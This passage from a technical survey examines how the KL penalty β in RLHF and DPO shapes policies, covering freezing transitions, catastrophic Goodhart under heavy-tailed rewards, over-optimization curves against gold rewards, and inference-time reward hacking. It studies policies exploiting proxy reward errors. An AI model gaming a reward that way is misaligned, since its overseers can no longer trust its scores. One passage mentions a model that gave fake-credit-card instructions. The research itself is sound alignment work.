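The random energy model, which Derrida solved in 1981, shows another way for a large system to change abruptly. It has 2ᴺ configurations, each with an independent, normally distributed energy of variance N/2. *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model* gives its freezing temperature as 1/(2√ln 2) ≈ 0.60. Above this temperature, the Gibbs distribution is spread over exponentially many configurations, as *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) explains. Below it, the distribution condenses onto far fewer.

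The average energy is continuous at the freezing temperature. Divided by N, it is −1/(2T) above that temperature and −√ln 2 ≈ −0.83 below it, and the two expressions agree at that point. Only the slope changes abruptly, so a plot of the average would show a kink.

To apply this to preference optimization, take m answers that are equally likely under the reference model and have independent normal scores with standard deviation σ. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) restates Derrida's result for m levels, which puts the freezing point at

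β = σ/√(2 ln m)

For a million answers and σ = 1, freezing occurs at β = 0.19. Before freezing, the average reward is λσ² and the KL distance is λ²σ²/2. At the freezing point, the KL distance reaches ln m, the distance of a model that always gives the same answer. The average reward also reaches the best score available, so lowering β further does not increase it.

In Derrida's random energy model, the freezing temperature stays fixed because the energies spread out as the system grows, but reward-model scores need not spread out with answer length. With σ fixed at 1, freezing moves from β = 0.19 for a million answers to 0.047 for 10¹⁰⁰ answers, and it approaches zero as answers get longer. Scores with a fixed upper limit also stop following a normal curve before they reach such extremes. A finite set of answers also rounds off the kink. The limiting formula gives 5.3 for the highest of a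 million standard normal scores, but the typical value is about 4.9. Finally, similar answers tend to get similar scores, whereas the model assumes that each configuration's energy is independent of the others.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) applies the same mathematics to randomly generated grammars and finds a freezing transition, below which a subset of preferred rules dominates. But it varies a "grammar temperature", which is a property of the grammar and involves no reward.

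*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) varies the sampling temperature, which makes a model's next-token probabilities more or less concentrated. It reports rapid changes near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5, and compares the one near 0.5 to a Schottky anomaly. A basic model that picked words only by their overall frequency also showed such a transition, so the change does not require interaction between words. Unlike β, sampling temperature adjusts a model's own probabilities one token at a time, without any reward for the whole answer.

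### Rewards with no upper limit

With infinitely many answers and no maximum reward, Z can be infinite. Suppose an answer from the reference model has a reward above r with probability e^(−ar). Then Z = a/(a − λ) and the average reward is 1/(a − λ), and both diverge as λ approaches a. With a = 5, the average reward is 0.4 at β = 0.4, 1 at β = 0.25, 4.2 at β = 0.21 and 40 at β = 0.201. At β = 0.2 and below there is no optimum, because the model can always improve the objective by moving probability further into the tail.

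An upper limit on the reward turns this divergence into a smooth crossover. If the scores stop at 20, the average reward is 2 at β = 0.222, 10 at β = 0.2 and 18 at β = 0.182. A limit of 200 would make the crossover's relative width ten times smaller. Both cases require the exponential tail to continue all the way to the limit, and even with a limit of 20, the top scores have a reference probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

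Jana (2005), in *Exponential Random Energy Model*, finds a matching freezing point at λ = 1 when the energies have exponential tails with rate 1, in the limit of many configurations. Unlike in Derrida's model, the distribution of energies does not have to widen as the system grows. So exponential tails can keep the critical β fixed even when the scale of the reward does not depend on length.

For heavier tails, Z diverges at every λ above zero. The objective then has no optimum at any β, so a theoretical sweep cannot be plotted.

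### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how heavy-tailed rewards could affect RLHF. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than every exponential as x grows. The paper's main theorem assumes that the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. It shows that, for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

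In the proof, the policy raises the total probability of answers scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. Since each of these answers scores more than t, together they add about c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P), where P is the original probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

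For instance, let the probability of a score above t be t⁻³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy draws 1% of its answers from the tail above t. This raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, only one answer in 100,000 comes from the tail. The average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus error. If utility is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can rise without limit at a tiny KL distance while average utility barely changes. They name this outcome after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To apply the theorem to language models, they assume that text is generated by appending tokens and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both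 assumptions fit standard RLHF.

Another theorem gives the opposite outcome when utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Average utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero. The light-tail condition is slightly too broad, because the paper's definition includes exponential tails, for which the optimum stops existing before β reaches zero. The limit makes sense for tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as normal ones.

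Independence between error and utility matters more. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it has light tails and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet as the proxy score rises, average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors on answers with utility just below 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but either value supports their point that light tails alone do not guarantee that utility keeps growing.

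#### How heavy are real tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the generated texts looked roughly normal, as did Pythia's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

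Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. By the crossing formula, it would overtake an average answer only once β fell to about 0.0014. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, though no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Results from two small reward models are also weak evidence about others.

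A real model can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues respond that a reward is effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over a wide enough range. Such a reward would still be unlikely to make a sweep jump. If the t⁻³ tail above stopped at a score of 1,000, the extreme answers would dominate once β fell below about 44. Every β in ordinary use would be far below that value, so the whole sweep would look bad.

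The theorem also does not show that training would find the policies that incur almost no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL distance would more likely both grow without limit, which might allow utility to grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the KL distance or steers it toward a target. They argue that once the proxy reward is very high, such training gains more by lowering the quality of ordinary answers than by making the extreme ones less frequent.

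They suggest a bounded or light-tailed reward as a remedy, but warn that this can misstate the goal. Clipped rewards, for example, would give a trading agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that can penalize large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence prevents unbounded reward for a class of reward distributions that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as t⁻³. The change still helps in the t⁻³ example. The policy's Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so moving further into the tail no longer reduces the penalty.

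### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A true jump can also occur with four possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1.1. Suppose an answer consists of two binary tokens that the model must choose independently. The reference model picks 1 with probability 0.4 for each token. The reward is 1 for 00, 1.1 for 11 and 0 for a mismatch.

The Gibbs policy would mix 00 and 11 and avoid mismatches, but mixing zeros and ones independently in both positions produces them. An independent policy therefore has to favour one matching answer, and the better one changes at β = 0.1/(2 ln 1.5) ≈ 0.123.

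| β | Share of 11 at the exact optimum | Share of 11 under the best independent policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.002% |
| 0.13 | 49% | under 0.001% |
| 0.12 | 51% | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 77% | over 99.99% |

The exact optimum barely changes between β = 0.13 and 0.12, but the best independent policy changes almost completely. Sampling β more finely would not reveal a best policy between the two, because the objective has two separate peaks among independent policies, and the lower peak becomes the higher one as β falls.

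Gradient training can miss the switch. If β falls gradually from a large value, training settles near 00 and stays there at every smaller β, because changing either token alone produces a mismatch and loses the reward. If training instead starts near 11 at β = 0.05 and β rises gradually, the model stays near 11 until β ≈ 0.38, where the share of 11 falls from 58% to 0.4%. This is hysteresis between two stable solutions, and more training steps would not remove it. A model trained at β = 0.2 could therefore favour either answer, depending on its training history.

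This example is deliberately crude. An ordinary language model sees the first token before it chooses the second, so it can represent the Gibbs policy here. A real network would produce a similar jump only if it could not mix two behaviours and the reward favoured each of them over the policies in between.

#### A bigram policy with a binary reward

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, by Dymetman, studies a less severe restriction. The answers are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the checker accepts the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The reference model can use both earlier tokens when it chooses the last one, and it produces accepted answers about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which conditions only on the previous token, so it has no direct access to the first token when it chooses the last.

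At the exact optimum, the nine accepted sequences would keep their relative probabilities as β fell. About half of the accepted answers would be sequences whose middle token differs from the other two. The bigram policy, trained for 8,000 steps at each β, behaved quite differently:

| β | Most likely sequences under the trained policy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences | 2.52 |
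| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 000 at 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 000 at 99.6% | 0.04 |

Dymetman explains the collapse by comparing the best available policy with the Gibbs policy, which it cannot reach. As β falls, a small advantage in acceptance rate eventually outweighs any difference in KL distance. A bigram model can easily get a high acceptance rate by memorizing one sequence, but it lacks the information needed to cover all nine in the right proportions. Collapse also occurred with eight different random reference models. Dymetman does not claim a jump, and entropy declines steadily across the β values in the table, though the table has too few points to rule one out.

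The restriction explains only part of the collapse. A bigram policy could always start with 0, choose any middle token and always end with 0, which would produce three accepted sequences and no rejected ones. This policy would be closer to the reference model than one that always writes 000, so it would score higher on the objective at every β above zero. The near-total collapse onto 000 at β = 0.05 and below must therefore come partly from the training process.

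Dymetman also trained an unrestricted policy, which can represent any distribution over the 27 sequences. It still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference model, but much less when training started from a solution trained at a moderate β. Unlike the two-token example, this objective has only one peak, so a long enough run should eventually reach the same policy from either start. The hysteresis here therefore reflects unfinished training. When measured results depend on the order of β values, as Pollanen reports for DPO, the cause could be either unfinished training or an objective with more than one peak.

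#### The special case of β = 0

Setting β to exactly zero can have a different effect from making it very small. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses gradient training on reasoning tasks with a KL coefficient that approaches zero. The coefficient stays positive because, with no penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. With any positive β, the optimum keeps all equally rewarded strategies in their original proportions.

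The discontinuity at β = 0 is real, but a developer would see it only after very long training. The penalty's strength is proportional to β, so a smaller β takes longer to counteract the collapse. In a run of ordinary length, β = 0.00001 and β = 0 would probably give nearly the same model.

### Thresholds and precedents

A paper can report a "critical β" even when behaviour changes smoothly with β. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that when the reward gap is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. By the Gibbs formula, a strategy that has 10% probability under the reference policy reaches 90% when its reward advantage is 4.4β and 99% when it is 6.8β. The probability rises smoothly, so the point where collapse begins depends on the percentage chosen to define it.

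*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar threshold for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. Wang varies β and defines the collapse boundary as the smallest value at which the fine-tuned model still covers enough of the clusters in its data. For configurations of a small molecule, the boundary was 0.224 when the model's internal representation followed a single normal distribution and 0.0032, or 71 times lower, when it followed a mixture of normals. Wang's rough calculation puts the difference at a factor of less than 1.5 at the exact optimum, and Wang attributes the remaining gap to the limited network and training. The result suggests that a real model can collapse at a much larger β than the exact optimum predicts, but Wang does not show that coverage is discontinuous at the boundary.

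*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) varies the proportion of wrong labels in GRPO training. Below a critical proportion, the model learns to give correct answers even on mislabelled examples, and above it the model learns the wrong answers. The KL penalty shifts the critical proportion by an amount proportional to β, so a change in β could reverse the direction of learning if the label noise is already close to critical. The derivation concerns the direction of individual updates, so it does not show that the final model would jump.

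Deterministic annealing, a clustering method that Rose, Gurewitz and Fox introduced in *Statistical Mechanics and Phase Transitions in Clustering* (1990), is a closer precedent. Each data point belongs to every cluster with a probability given by a Gibbs formula, and a temperature sets how strongly distance from the cluster's centre matters. At high temperature, all the centres sit at the average of the data. They begin to separate when the temperature falls below twice the largest variance of the data in any direction.

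The temperature corresponds to β because it weights entropy against fit. The transition is exact even for a small dataset, because a few centres have to represent all the points. But the centres start at the same position and move apart gradually, so their positions have a kink but no jump. The independent two-token policy behaves the same way if 00 and 11 both have a reward of 1 and the reference model is uniform. It gives the two answers equal probability until β falls to 0.5, then increasingly favours one of them.

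*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) proves that varying weight decay, a penalty on the size of a network's weights, can produce a transition with a kink in networks with one hidden layer and a jump in deeper ones. For example, consider a network with one weight per layer, trained to make the product of its weights equal 1. Its loss is the squared error plus γ times the sum of the squared weights. With two layers, the best product falls continuously to zero as γ rises to 1. With three layers, it falls from 1 to 0.5 as γ rises to 0.40, then jumps to zero. Gradient training that starts from the larger solution can stay there until γ ≈ 0.47, while training that starts near zero stays near zero at any positive γ.

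Weight decay and the KL penalty both trade accuracy against distance from a starting point, but weight decay measures the distance of the weights from zero, while the KL penalty measures the change in the distribution of answers. The starting points also differ. When all three weights are near zero, changing any one of them has almost no effect on the output, which is why training can get stuck there. Small changes to the weights of a reference model that already writes fluent text usually do change its answers, so at a large β the model should respond to the reward gradually. Any jump of this kind would have to come at a smaller β, after the model has moved far enough for a separate solution to become better.

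## Over-optimization curves: experiments with a known gold reward

The most harmful jump would be a sudden drop in answer quality while the proxy reward keeps rising. Detecting it requires a second, more trustworthy score, computed thousands of times. Human judgements are too expensive at that scale, so most experiments use a large reward model as the gold reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold score typically rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept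 rising.

A simple formula fits each method. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the initial model, the gain in gold reward is approximately

d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The paper writes them as α and β, but that β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, a measures how much optimization raises the gold reward, and b measures how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Larger proxies have a smaller b, so they can be optimized further before the gold reward falls.

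The best-of-n formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula fits well over most of the range but must fail near zero KL divergence, where its slope becomes infinite.

Normally distributed noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the decline. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward. So either the noise has another distribution, such as the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, or the proxy makes systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy misjudging answers unlike those in its training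 data.

### The curve is flat at its peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward with respect to d is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d. It reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·e^(a/b − 1).

Rescaling each curve by its own peak removes both constants. If x is d divided by the value of d at the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its peak value is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning.

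| KL distance, relative to the peak | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | below the starting level | 0% |

A developer who overshoots the best KL distance by 50% therefore loses only 2% to 5% of the gain. The loss is gradual at first and becomes serious only at several times the best distance.

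The KL distance at which the gold reward peaks depends much more on the optimization method than on the size of the model being optimized. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 6-billion-parameter model, its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

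Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during the run should make the gold reward peak at a larger d. Gao and colleagues consider a run divided into k stages that each cover an equal share of the total d, with a new proxy for each stage. If a and b stay the same and the values of d add up across stages, the gold reward becomes d(a − b ln(d/k)). The best d and the peak gold reward are then both k times larger. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail if the stages become very short.

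All these curves relate gold reward to KL distance, so we can learn little about β from them. If the KL distance jumped from 5 to 50 nats when β fell below some value, a plot of gold reward against KL distance would show a gap between two groups of points, but both groups could lie on the same smooth curve. Almost all of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs also had no KL penalty, so each of those curves follows one run through training at β = 0.

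### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in one experiment, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With a strong penalty, it levelled off. Runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, but the penalized runs stopped at a smaller distance, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early.

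The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance. This agrees with the theory, since the Gibbs policy has the highest possible proxy reward at its KL distance. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two scores widened, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of the KL distance, and they do not know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty.

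If the equivalence with early stopping holds, β only determines where on the curve a run ends, so the gold reward could jump only if that end point jumped. Checking for such a jump was not the purpose of the experiment and would take many closely spaced values of β.

### The same hump without a reward model

Models trained with DPO also over-optimize, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the DPO margin Δ. IPO uses (βΔ − 1)², and SLiC uses the larger of 1 − βΔ and zero. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to measure how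 often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

A smaller β led to a larger KL distance, and as the KL distance grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The 1B model reached much larger KL distances than the others under the same settings and over-optimized almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fits about as well as their formula. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but not one particular formula for it.

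Each win rate comes from only 256 posts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, and a drop of a few points between neighbouring values of β could easily be chance. The hump is still believable because it recurs across methods and model sizes, and Rafailov and colleagues found it again with Gemma2-2B on a different dataset.

The effect of β also depends on the length of training. Most 6.9B runs with a small β performed best within the first quarter of the data, then declined as the KL distance kept growing. Small values of β would therefore look worse in a sweep that measures every model at the end of training than in one that stops earlier.

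Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which many different policies can minimize. Their simplest example has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first two, with each answer preferred once. If the reference model assigns those two answers equal probability, any trained model that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to zero, with nearly all the probability on the third answer, which never appears in the data.

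To test whether training reaches such solutions, they trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. With β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths that were absent from the preference data. Repeated DPO runs at β = 0.1 also gave noisy results. Two language models trained at neighbouring values of β could therefore differ because training reached different solutions, even if the change in β had little effect.

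### A sweep in which the smallest β did best

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) swept β in an online version of DPO. The current model writes two new stories for each prompt, and a language model judge picks the better one by answering "A" or "B". For the gold reward, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. This model compared stories from different stages of training, and they converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

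The sweep covered β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The smallest value reached the highest peak gold rating, 1122, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the higher-rated policy wins about 99% of comparisons. Ratings did not rise consistently as β fell, because β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01.

The sweep probably covered only the rising side of the hump, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with it. At β = 0.1, the gold rating was still improving at the last measurement, when it reached 378. The gold model's ratings can fall, as they did in a longer run with a judge that reasoned before answering. In that run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

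The KL values from this sweep, 0.061 at the β = 0.1 peak and 0.887 at the β = 0.002 peak, are hard to interpret because the original plotting code smoothed them before saving them. Some of the saved values are even negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance. Raychev and colleagues therefore do not derive a safe KL distance from them or claim that 0.002 is the best possible β. Neighbouring β values in the sweep also differ by factors of 2 to 5, so an entire crossover could occur between two of them.

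### Sweeps that need no training

Training may stop short of the optimum or converge to one of several solutions. Some methods avoid this by reweighting the model's outputs without changing its weights, so they are the closest available tests of the Gibbs policy.

#### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) prove that its output distribution approaches the Gibbs policy as n grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats, this bound requires 28 samples at β = 1 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. The bound covers the worst case, and many reward distributions need fewer samples.

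For a fixed n, the output probabilities vary smoothly with β, so they cannot jump during a sweep. But the sweep can miss a steep crossover in the Gibbs policy. For example, only 0.1% of batches of 1,000 answers contain the earlier one-in-a-million exploit, so soft best-of-1,000 can produce it at most 0.1% of the time at any β, whereas the Gibbs policy produces it 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1.

#### One peak or several

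Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, measured gold rewards for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and a third method. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, with an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the gold reward. They trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences labelled by AlpacaRM, in some cases with 25% label noise. Where over-optimization occurred, the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the peak without the decline. If a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimize.

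The covariance rule for the Gibbs policy explains where the peak lies. As β falls, the gold reward rises as long as answers with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher gold rewards under the current policy. It peaks when the covariance between the two rewards reaches zero. The slope with respect to β is zero there, so the gold reward is also flat in β near its peak, at least under the exact Gibbs policy.

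Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They state it for every bounded, non-negative gold reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gold reward is 1 for answers with a proxy reward between 0.7 and 0.9 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. As β decreases, the average gold reward under the Gibbs policy rises from 0.20 when β is very large to 0.39 at β = 0.2, falls to 0.06 at β = 0.02, and rises again to 0.63 at β = 0.001.

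If the gold reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, the over-optimization curve has a single peak for both best-of-n and the Gibbs policy. Without that condition, a smooth curve can have several turns, and a coarse sweep could make it look erratic.

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, it needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the Gibbs policy to reach the same average reward. Varying the average number of answers therefore nearly reproduces a sweep of β.

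Replacing scores with percentiles always spreads them evenly. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but it matters for the Gibbs policy, which depends on the gaps between scores. On a percentile scale, the one-in-a-million exploit occupies only the top millionth, and β has to fall by a factor of 22 to raise the exploit's share from 10% to 90%. With the original scores, a factor of 1.4 is enough. Best-of-Poisson, which assumes an even spread, therefore doesn't show how sharply the policy can change with raw scores.

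#### Exact sampling from short lists

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use multiple-choice questions with at most five answers, so they can calculate every probability and sample from the Gibbs policy exactly. They also add tempering, which raises the reference probabilities to a power t. The log-odds between two answers then equal t times the reference log-odds, plus the reward gap divided by β. Halving t therefore doubles the β at which two answers are equally likely. For example, if the reference favours the lower-reward answer by a million to one and the reward gap is 2, lowering t from 1 to 0.5 raises that β from 0.145 to 0.29.

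Wang and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, as the reference model. It was right 63.4% of the time by itself. They paired it with an artificial proxy reward whose accuracy they could adjust, and tuned the weights on 200 questions. With t fixed at 1 and negative weights excluded, the best weight on the reward fell to zero once the proxy's accuracy dropped to about 40%, roughly chance level. Overall accuracy declined gradually toward the reference model's. But they report results only at the tuned weights, so their experiment does not show how behaviour changes when β moves away from the best setting.

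#### Changing β while the model writes

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, compared a sampling-time sweep with models retrained at the same values of β. Their method starts from one model trained at a known β. If that model is the exact optimum, the optimum at β/s is proportional to

π₀(y) × [π(y)/π₀(y)]ˢ

where π is that trained model. With s = 2, for example, a model trained at β = 0.1 yields the optimum for β = 0.05. The reward cancels out, so the method needs only the two models' probabilities.

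Normalizing this formula over all possible answers is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time, mixing the two models' scores for each possible next token.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model trained at β = 0.1 and effective β values from 0.2 to 0.01. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the results on 1,000 posts. The sampled and retrained models had similar win rates over the whole range, and 0.1 was too large for both. This suggests that average quality changes predictably with β. The two sets of models agreed less on how often they gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, and their results diverged as the effective β fell below 0.1.

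Changing the KL coefficient also had a gentle effect on the chat model Zephyr-7B. Liu and colleagues varied s from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and the score on a conversation benchmark stayed near its maximum around s = 0.5. When they retrained the model at the corresponding β of 0.2, it scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original at β = 0.1.

Working token by token can nevertheless hide a crossover. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit consists of six tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference model, and earns its reward of 2 only when complete. Start from the exact optimum at β = 1 and apply the method with s = 10. The token-by-token version produces the exploit only 0.017% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the exact optimum at β = 0.1. The first few tokens barely change the chance of completing the exploit, so the method hardly raises their probability, and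 the model rarely gets far enough for the method to make the remaining tokens much more likely.

A follow-up, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), trains a model to reproduce the mixed next-token probabilities, which avoids running two models at once. It has the same limitation because its target is the same token-by-token mixture.

### What a gold score can miss

A gold reward is also a model, so it can share the proxy's mistakes. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with 79% of held-out Reddit votes, but those votes were on stories written by people, so its reliability on stories from a heavily optimized model is unknown. They also found that judges that answer directly usually train better policies than judges that reason first. When they checked this with a different language model, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close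 to half to confirm the finding.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows an error in the gold reward and how average scores can hide what happens on a single question. They asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and tracked the best-of-n answer as n increased. The proxy score never fell, but the gold score did. At n = 10 the answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to 1,000 it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

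The changes here look abrupt partly because they come from a single set of samples, and repeated draws would smooth them out. But the average over many prompts does not show such changes even when they are real. Suppose that at some β the policy switches entirely to an exploit on 2% of prompts, which lowers the gold score on those prompts by one standard deviation. The average then falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. With 1,000 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is about 0.03 standard deviations, so the drop could not be distinguished from sampling noise.

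An average can rise while one behaviour becomes dominant. In one of Raychev and colleagues' most successful settings, where the policy and the direct judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating opened with the same line. The gold rating does not show whether that line spread gradually or suddenly.

In an example that matters more for safety, Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions. At s = 1/6 (β = 0.6), the answer condemned crime but still gave a general overview of the method. At β = 0.1 it strongly advised against the idea, and at β = 0.01 it warned against it in increasingly garbled language. These are single answers, so they do not show how the refusal rate changes between settings. Measuring that rate at closely spaced values of β would test for a jump more directly than any average quality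 score.

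## Sweeps and collapses in reinforcement learning

Published sweeps of β in reinforcement learning usually include only two to four values, because each value requires a full training run. In most sweeps, behaviour changes gradually with β or hardly at all. The abrupt changes researchers have reported happen partway through a run or when the learning rate changes.

### A larger reward model tolerates a smaller β

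*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an early sweep, with β values of 0.05, 0.0325, 0.025 and 0.01. The paper used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a chat model built on Llama 2, on about 61,000 prompts, and compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, both fitted to GPT-4's preferences.

With the 13B reward model, overall performance on 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β shrank. With the 70B reward model, performance fell less and peaked at a smaller β. Ivison and colleagues therefore used β = 0.05 with the smaller reward model and 0.0325 with the larger one, and report exact scores only for those settings. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to a fixed competitor's.

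| Model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B reward model, β = 0.05 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B reward model, β = 0.0325 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |

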